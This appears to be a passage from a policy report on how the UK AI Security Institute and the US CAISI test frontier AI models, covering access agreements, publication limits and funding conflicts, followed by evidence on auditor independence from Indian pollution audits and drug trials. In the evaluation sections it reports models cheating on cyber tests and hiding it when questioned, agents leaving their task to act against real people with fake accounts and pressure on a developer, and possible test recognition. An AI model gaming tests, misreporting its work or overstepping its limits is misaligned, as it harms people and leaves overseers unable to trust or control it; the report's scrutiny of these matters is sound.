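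The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so taxpayers fund it. It grew out of a government taskforce that started in 2023 with £100 million. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Bloomberg describes it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. The institute's *Fourth progress report*, published shortly before the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, counted just over 30 technical researchers. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

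### Three memoranda

In 2025 DSIT signed memoranda of understanding with three AI companies. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) came out in February, on the day the institute changed its name. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July, and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) in December. All three are mainly about economic growth and public services, and each has one paragraph about the institute.

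| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | No promise | No promise | "Priority technical access" to frontier models |
| Information | Joint research on capabilities and security risks will continue | The two sides "may" develop a new programme for sharing technical information | More technical exchange, including signs that AI progress is accelerating |
| Publication of test results | No terms | No terms | No terms |
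| Commercial ties | AI tools for public services, and possible work on science, start-ups and infrastructure | AI across government, and a possible part in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centres | A possible "Gemini for Government" offer, and a version of Gemini based on England's school curriculum |
| Legal force | None | None | None, though it runs for 36 months |

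Only Google promised access, and the memorandum doesn't define "priority" access. Google could keep this promise by giving the institute a helpful-only model two months before launch, or by giving it the ordinary public version a day early. The memorandum sets no minimum lead time and doesn't mention the chain of thought or the model's internals, so nobody could place the promised access on Charnock and colleagues' scale of access levels.

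The memoranda also leave room for separate, binding agreements. Any detailed rules on testing, such as who reads a draft report and what the institute must keep secret, would have to be in such agreements. The public can't tell from the memoranda whether a company has a veto over a report, a right to correct errors or no say.

*Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), Google DeepMind's own announcement, describes a research partnership that goes beyond testing. The company would share models, data and ideas with the institute, and the two would publish together. The research topics include ways to monitor a model's chain of thought, AI's emotional effects on users, and its effects on jobs. This could produce valuable research, as OpenAI's work with MIT did, but it means the institute will write papers with a company whose models it also tests.

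Google's memorandum has the most careful terms on commercial ties of the three. Under it, taking part will neither help nor hurt Google in future competitions for government contracts, and neither side intends to do anything that would create a conflict of interest. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda each have only a short line about not prejudicing later procurement.

### Two joint tests in late 2024

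The institute's first published tests, in May 2024, covered models that were already public, and it identified them by colours instead of names. By the end of that year it was naming them.

Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. The UK institute and its US counterpart had already tested the model's safeguards and its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls this joint testing, but the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The institutes reported only the US results for biology.

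Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentioned the government tests when the model came out, but US AISI and UK AISI (2024) did not publish their technical report until 19 November. For four weeks, customers could read that two governments had tested the model but not what they had found. This gave Anthropic some reputational cover, even if everyone acted in good faith and the institutes just needed longer to write up their work.

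*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, by the Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for AI regulation, argued that the results showed "significant shortcomings" in both biology and safeguards. The group was alarmed by how well the model did at biology when testers gave it specialist software. The institutes had therefore published unwelcome findings about a named Anthropic product, but it had already been on sale for a month and stayed on sale.

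According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the UK and US institutes tested o1 before its release on 5 December 2024. OpenAI mentioned the tests in o1's system card but said they were "not included in this report". It described the model tested as "a version of the o1 model", which leaves open how closely it matched the released version. The US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report on o1, dated the same month, includes a section on the limits of the results. Readers who wanted the governments' findings had to look outside OpenAI's system card.

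### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

The institute had become much more ambitious by 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April that year and limited access to selected organisations. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test.

The first was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system to reach hidden text. The institute averaged five runs, each with up to 50 million tokens. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

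Those challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack requires many steps in a row. The institute therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take people an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second network, "Cooling Tower".

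The institute made clear that its test networks had nobody defending them and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company systems once someone gave it network access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Scores were still rising when the model reached its limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better.

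The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of the same model, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could easily be chance, but no earlier model had finished "Cooling Tower". The result is a good example of the problem Brundage and colleagues raised about companies changing a system after a test. The first evaluation had become out of date, and no one could tell from the product name.

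The published evaluation doesn't disclose how long the institute had with Mythos Preview or what access Anthropic gave it, and it mentions no change to the release. Anthropic may not have wanted to suppress the findings. A high hacking score warns governments, but it also advertises a model that Anthropic offers to security specialists.

### More damaging findings, and an accident

Other results were less welcome to the companies. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had caught five out of five frontier models cheating in its cyber tests. Most of them did not disclose the cheating when questioned, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. This finding is useful to customers deciding whether to trust an AI agent's account of its own work, but no company would advertise it.

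The following month the institute had to report an incident in one of its own cyber evaluations, in which AI agents had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker would have. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes what seems to be the same incident, in which the model pressed a real software developer to approve harmful code.

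Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. But they disagreed publicly about whether newer models had behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the test, which would be much less reassuring. The institute depends on Anthropic for access, so disputing the company's explanation shows some independence and is better evidence of it than any benchmark score.

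The incident also shows that outside testing carries its own risks, as Hurel and colleagues warned. The institute paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), it announced that it could resume most of its work after restricting internet access, monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidering their design. The pause came at a bad time because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "critical" for cyber capability, in early September. The institute tested Astra but may not have been able to run its full set of cyber tests.

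The institute may do its most useful work out of public view. According to DSIT's annual report, cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri, pre-deployment evaluations had identified dozens of vulnerabilities. If companies fixed them before release, as Brundage and colleagues report for some safety problems, the public was safer. But people outside the government and the companies can't tell which vulnerabilities the institute found, which the companies fixed, or whether any model was released with a known one. The figure also comes from DSIT, which has an interest in the institute looking effective.

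The AI Security Institute has not asked for the power to make companies fix problems. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help companies develop better practices, which might later become formal standards, but says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

### How Britain lost access in September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving the institute access, though it had let US organisations test the model. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, mentions fears of growing protectionism among American developers.

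Three weeks later, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior US official said the policy applied "because they're American companies". The stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request affected models both companies had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

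A short delay for security reasons is defensible when a model is good at hacking. But the institute exists to give the British government early warning, and it loses much of its value if it gets a model only after release.

The memoranda gave Britain no remedy, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had promised access in them, and even a promise would not have been binding. When asked about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The reply may have been sensible diplomacy, but it gave the public little idea that anything was wrong.

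The White House had reversed its position by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, starting from the Politico report. The total is 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. The reversal allowed the companies to share models with Britain again but did not require them to.

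In the earlier cases, the company was the party one would expect to end the arrangement. Here a foreign government interrupted the arrangement, apparently with the companies' cooperation, and might do so again. The institute can still test public models, and it has compared the hacking abilities of open models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro with those of closed ones, but it can't warn anyone about models it hasn't had access to.

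### Investment, former lab staff and company money

DSIT is responsible for both testing AI companies' products and attracting their investment. Its press release on the Google agreement, DSIT (2025), said that a technology pact with the United States had helped to secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in November 2025 alone. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* on that pact lists cooperation between the two countries' AI institutes alongside the promotion of AI exports. A minister who had just announced a new data centre might not want the institute to embarrass the company building it.

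The government is also a customer. DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments* describes a government tool that uses GPT-4o to sort the public's replies to consultations. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. Anthropic said the project built on the February 2025 memorandum. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggests that officials who depend on a company's tools may favour it in policy decisions, but it also notes that OpenAI's memorandum leaves Britain free to buy from the company's rivals.

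Staff links to the companies are a subtler problem. The institute needs people who understand how companies build and test frontier models, and most of them learned it at those companies. Former employees know what to ask for and may notice when an answer is incomplete, but they may also have friends there or hope to return. The institute pays less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, which makes a move to a lab tempting. Civil service rules on declaring interests and on taking jobs after leaving reduce the risk, but they can't stop staff from wanting to stay on good terms with a future employer.

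Some company money reaches the institute's research programmes. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control and acting as people intend. Anthropic backed it, and Amazon's cloud business offered computing power. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. The fund supports outside researchers, so it doesn't pay the people who test these companies' models. But it makes the companies partners in one of the institute's main projects, and a public dispute over a test result could put their contributions at risk.

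None of this proves that the institute has softened a finding. The reports on cheating and on Mythos 5 both came after DSIT had signed all three memoranda. Because the institute is publicly funded, it could lose a company's cooperation without having to dismiss its testers, so it is more secure than an evaluator that depends on fees. It also gives METR some of that security by helping to fund it.

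The pressures could increase if the government adopts Cavanaugh and Camilleri's main proposal. They want the institute to rely less on early access and to help build a British industry of AI testing firms, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The institute would help set the requirements firms must meet for sensitive government work, and a separate accreditation body would certify the firms. More testers would be useful, but an institute tasked with helping British testing firms win business would have another reason to avoid upsetting AI companies, which would be those firms' customers.

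### The six questions

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who set the scope? | The institute designs its own tests, mainly for threats to security. Companies decide which unreleased models it gets. |
| What could outsiders see and verify? | It has tested several models before release. The memoranda set no minimum for time or depth of access. |
| Who paid? | British taxpayers. AI companies contribute to the Alignment Project, and the institute's parent department wants their investment. |
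| Who could stop or alter publication? | The memoranda contain no terms on this. The institute has published unwelcome results about named models, in one case four weeks after release. |
| Who could end the arrangement? | Any of the companies. In September 2026 a request from the US government also interrupted access. |
| Did a finding oblige anyone to act? | No. Companies have fixed some problems before release, but they chose to do so. |

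## The US government's testing agreements with five AI companies

The American body that tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 alongside the British institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that the latest name followed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch.

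Britain's memoranda with AI companies are mostly about economic growth. The American agreements are about testing, and five companies have signed them.

### How two agreements became five

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum giving the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that neither memorandum was legally binding.

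Six months later, the institute was expecting deep staff cuts from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. Most of its employees were still on probation, which made them easy to dismiss. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Fortune (2025) that the savings from the cuts would be "trivial". Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) credits the institute's survival to pressure from Congress, support from the tech industry and the expertise of its staff.

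Musk's AI company, xAI, had meanwhile signed an agreement to work with the institute. Musk therefore had influence over whether the people who might test his company's models kept their jobs. Even if he never tried to use that influence, the institute depended more directly on someone it was meant to check than any private evaluator in the earlier cases did.

When the institute became CAISI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

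The word "safety" appears throughout the 2024 release but not in the 2026 one. Some of that is political fashion, but the agreements' stated purpose has also changed. The 2024 agreements were for research on AI's capabilities, its safety risks and ways to reduce them. The 2026 agreements are meant to give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do and of "the state of international AI competition". Lutnick also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government, so the companies now bring their concerns to the same office that tests their models.

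### What the testers get

CAISI tests models before and after release, and it has tested some that companies have not released. NIST reports that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part through a taskforce called TRAINS.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which no nonprofit evaluator could arrange alone. To test whether a model can work out a military secret, for example, an examiner has to know the secret. A government laboratory can write and grade such a test without showing the questions to the company or anyone else.

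NIST's description leaves out much of what Charnock and colleagues include in their access levels. It sets no minimum time for a test and doesn't mention the chain of thought, retraining or the model's internals. NIST's word "frequently" also means that developers have sometimes kept the safeguards on, and NIST doesn't identify those cases.

The release also does not list the dangers that CAISI looks for, beyond calling them risks to national security, though the center's known work gives some idea. The 2024 tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards, and later work has examined security weaknesses in Chinese models and dangerous chemistry. The release does not mention the effects of chatbots on their users or the danger of a model acting against its developer's wishes. The second danger became a national issue two months after the release, when OpenAI's agents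 attacked Hugging Face.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. If CAISI had received that amount throughout and spent it all on evaluations, they would have cost an average of about $420,000 at most, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues gave for their most basic level of audit. Experts paid by other agencies may allow CAISI to do more with its budget, but few of the 40 evaluations can have been long investigations.

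### What happens after a bad result

The two releases summarise the agreements without reproducing them, and neither mentions a right to delay or block a model. The 2026 release says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". If CAISI found a serious flaw a week before a launch, it could warn the company and other parts of the government, but the company would decide what to do.

Companies have acted on some warnings. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can use a computer, and that it had fixed them within one business day. This work was useful and made customers safer. But OpenAI chose to publicise it, and companies have most reason to publicise quick repairs that make both sides look good. The public has no comparable record of warnings that companies rejected.

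The government can restrict access to a model by other means. In June 2026 it banned foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, a step the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic". On 26 June, the day METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release the GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

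These episodes show that a voluntary agreement with the US government may be less voluntary than it looks. A company that refused to cooperate with CAISI might worry about export controls or losing government business. But this pressure is a poor substitute for a legal power to stop a dangerous release. Officials can apply it without a test result, or ignore a bad result if they like the company, and outsiders can't compare the decision with the evidence. In July, Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported on two House bills that would let federal authorities halt a model and require audits by firms accredited by the Commerce Department. Congress has not passed either.

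### More than 40 evaluations, and at least four public reports

NIST's May release doesn't list the 40 evaluations or identify the models. At least four of the centre's reports on particular models are public:

| Date | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with the UK institute) | Anthropic, US |
| December 2024 | o1 (with the UK institute) | OpenAI, US |
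| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek, China |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China |

There may be other published reports. The two DeepSeek reports may not count towards the 40, since NIST was describing work under its agreements and DeepSeek isn't one of the five companies. But even if CAISI had published twice as many reports, about four-fifths of its evaluations would still be private.

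Critics could fairly say that CAISI publishes on Chinese models but rarely on American ones. The two reports in the table on American models come from the Biden years, while the two from the CAISI years are about DeepSeek and use American models mainly for comparison. Four reports are too few to prove a policy, and there is also an innocent explanation. Anyone can download DeepSeek's open models, so CAISI needs no permission to test them and has no confidential information to protect, whereas testing an American company's unreleased model involves the company's confidential information.

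That explanation is convincing for a model still in development, but less convincing for one that has been on sale for six months, which CAISI could test again like any other customer. Politics probably matters as well. In a June letter to the White House, Senator Budd's office (2026) praised the DeepSeek research for helping businesses to "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". Under a mandate to enhance American innovation, it is easier to justify publishing a rival country's faults than an American company's.

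The imbalance can mislead people even if every report is accurate. A hospital comparing DeepSeek with an American model can read about DeepSeek's vulnerabilities but not about its competitor's. Because the hospital knows that the government tests the American company's models, it may take the lack of published findings as a good sign. All five companies can gain some reputational cover this way without saying anything untrue.

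### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models, at least while officials carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials were increasingly worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue its evaluations internally.

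There are good reasons to keep some of this work secret. A public report can expose flaws that a company hasn't yet fixed and reveal to attackers which model is best at breaking into networks. Disclosing classified tests can also reveal how much the government knows or worries about a weapon.

CAISI could publish some of its findings without giving anyone a method of attack, as the British institute did with its Mythos Preview results. It could name the model and the subject of the test, state the broad result and keep the rest classified. It could also delay a report until the company had fixed the problem. A permanent ban on publication protects companies from embarrassment as well as the public from attackers, and readers can't tell how much it does of each.

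Ted Budd, the Republican senator who had praised the DeepSeek reports, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". By August, more members of Congress were asking about the missing reports. In November, ABC News reported that the centre still had not resumed publishing.

The centre still publishes on methods. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Better methods will help other evaluators, but the public can't learn from a testing guide whether a particular model passed.

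### The National Security Agency as examiner

The executive order behind the pause, signed on 2 June 2026, gave much of the testing of AI's hacking abilities to other parts of the government. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified benchmarking process. Developers are asked to share models above a secret threshold, called "covered frontier models", with the government before release. The Journal reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

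Developers would share these models for up to 30 days, or about 21 business days, which is just over Charnock and colleagues' minimum for their lowest level of access. But 30 days is the most the government can ask for, and there is no minimum, so a company that offered three days would still be taking part. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its errors. Liu wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and are financially independent of AI companies. But because they depend on government agencies, they would be better at correcting the NSA's technical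 mistakes than at resisting a political decision.

The order also lets the NSA's director decide when to share an assessment with developers and researchers, according to Budd's letter. This could defeat one purpose of testing, since a company can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes timely repair as one of the order's aims, so the NSA presumably intends to share most of what it finds. But the decision remains with the NSA, and an intelligence agency may sometimes have its own reasons to keep a weakness secret.

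The administration finalised the tests in August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. An official gave no immediate details of what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and the public had no test results either.

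### Scale AI: an outside evaluator that Meta bought into

CAISI has outside help writing its tests. In February 2025 the institute brought in an outside evaluator, Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers and governments. Four months later Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work.

The partnership continued and released its first product, a chemistry test called DualChem, in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject. Experts assembled 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses, and Scale tested about 30 leading models on them. The models were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. Even when a model recognised that a question might have a dangerous use, it usually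 answered anyway. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern.

Those findings reflect badly on the whole industry, and nothing in them suggests that Scale favoured Meta. But Meta competes with the companies whose models Scale is testing. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that a good government test depends on keeping its questions away from the models. As with FrontierMath, people may trust the test less if one competitor might be able to see the questions. Scale could reduce this worry by publishing its rules for keeping the questions from Meta's staff and letting CAISI check them.

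A government that relies on private testers needs a plan in case their ownership changes. For example, it could require an evaluator to report a new investor at once, and it could reserve the right to end the contract or take over the test. The institute's judgement of Scale in February 2025 may have been sound, but Scale's ownership has changed since then.

### Three directors in 2026

CAISI also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, then removed him within days. A week later, according to MeriTalk, it appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and later worked at MITRE, a research nonprofit. Fall announced the May agreements and resigned in July. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason and promised a successor "in the coming weeks".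 NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily and was still doing both jobs in November.

Burns had the kind of experience that the British institute values, but he would have been supervising tests of his former employer's models. A Commerce official from outside the industry would have fewer conflicts of interest but might know less about what to ask for. The frequent changes are harder to defend than either choice, because negotiating with five companies over access and confidentiality requires someone who expects to still be in the job when the next model arrives.

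In the autumn, officials asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office as well, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that political staff could soften or withhold findings to please the industry. The White House didn't answer the news agency's specific questions, but said that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, the task force that coordinates federal AI policy.

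The critics' fear is plausible because softening would be hard to detect. METR's readers can at least compare its reports with its redaction statements. The White House could remove the main warning from an unpublished CAISI evaluation before it reached other agencies, without the company, Congress or the public knowing. There is no evidence that this has happened. A written rule requiring the centre's scientists to approve the final text, like the one that protected the academics in Meta's election study, would make it less likely.

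### The six questions

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who set the scope? | The government chooses the risks, mainly those to national security. Companies take part voluntarily. |
| What could outsiders see and verify? | CAISI sees unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards, and can test them in classified settings. NIST's releases set no minimum time and don't mention access to internals. |
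| Who paid? | American taxpayers, at $10 million a year. One of the centre's testing partners, Scale AI, is 49% owned by Meta. |
| Who could stop or alter publication? | The administration stopped public reports on models in June 2026. NIST's releases don't reveal whether companies have a veto too. |
| Who could end the arrangement? | NIST's releases don't say. No law requires the companies to continue, and the administration can change the centre's work or leadership at will. |
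| Did a finding oblige anyone to act? | No. Companies have fixed some flaws voluntarily. The government has restricted two releases by other means. |

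## What experiments and reviews show about who pays the checker

The AI arrangements described so far differ in too many ways to show which terms produce honest reports. METR refuses company money and has criticised Anthropic's evidence, but Epoch AI took OpenAI's money and still published a score that embarrassed the company. To isolate the effect of payment, a researcher would have to change the terms for some checkers but not others, then compare both sets of reports with the truth. Four economists came close to doing this with checks on factory pollution in India.

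### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes two years of work with the environmental regulator in the industrial state of Gujarat. Since 1996 a court order had required many of the state's most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

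As safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Plants under the usual system said they paid about $480 on average. A full audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about $800, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to act on and only skimmed them.

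The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
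- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' readings earned more. The most accurate half got about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and true pollution in both groups. The estimates below combine eight pollutants.

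| | Readings over the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings over the legal limit, according to repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | About 16% | About 44% |
| New system | About 33% | About 39% |

The old system did worst on particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but the repeat checks found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Auditors seem to have chosen numbers low enough to be legal but not so low that they looked suspicious.

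The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and those firms reported more violations at the plants that hadn't chosen or paid them. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in wastewater, and the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This pattern matches the regulator's behavior, as it threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a plant was slightly over. The average drop also depends on a few extremely dirty plants, and roughly halves if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

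Plants changed their behavior in response to honest reports mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them. This is a concern for AI because none of the arrangements in the earlier sections required anyone to act on a bad result.

### Why the trial can't single out payment

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. The trial therefore doesn't show that paying auditors from a central fund would be enough by itself.

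Duflo and colleagues argue from economic theory that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If plants didn't pay their auditors but could still choose them, auditors would have a reason to be lenient. If an outside body assigned the auditors but let plants negotiate the fee, the fee might not cover the cost of taking measurements. Higher fees without repeat checks would let auditors keep the extra money and go on making up numbers. Repeat checks alone would do little to deter auditors who could still win work by being known as lenient.

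Auditors under the new system reported higher pollution from the first season, a year before they could earn bonuses for accuracy, so the bonuses can't explain the whole improvement. Reported pollution jumped again when the bonuses started. But the researchers introduced the bonuses for everyone in the new system at once, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

Another limit is that, over a longer period, the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they were checking. The researchers also raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether factories would have accepted a levy. The new system cost roughly $1,300 more per plant and produced perhaps $7,300 in benefits, though Duflo and colleagues call these figures "far from definitive".

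### Sponsored drug studies

Medicine has far more evidence about sponsorship, but it comes mostly from comparing existing studies, not from randomly assigning sponsors. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. It combined evidence from 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding.

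| Outcome in sponsored studies, compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | No rating in the summary |

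A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The estimate for harms comes from only four papers and is too uncertain to show whether the two groups differ.

Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better at blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment). Lundh and colleagues concluded that these checks didn't detect an industry bias that was present. A reader could therefore read a sponsored study closely, find nothing wrong, and still get too favourable an impression of the product.

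Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reports that the review's senior author, Lisa Bero, called this "definitive evidence" of bias. Her claim is stronger than the quality ratings in the table support. Part of the pattern could also arise without bias, because a company that drops its weak drugs early and pays for large trials only of promising ones will have more successes, even if every trial is fair.

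Other reviews have mixed findings. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials funded entirely by industry favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 80% of those that also had other funding. But *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* combined seven reports covering 1,110 studies and found no clear link (risk ratio 1.08, interval 0.87 to 1.34) between industry funding and spin, which is wording that makes results sound better than they are. In *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019) were uncertain whether reviewers' financial conflicts were associated with different results, but still advised patients and doctors to prefer reviews without such conflicts.

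### How the choice of question can favour the sponsor

Suppose two companies sell rival cholesterol pills. Each tests a full dose of its own pill against a half dose of the other's, and each finds that its own works better. Both results may be correct, but a doctor still won't know which pill works better at the same dose.

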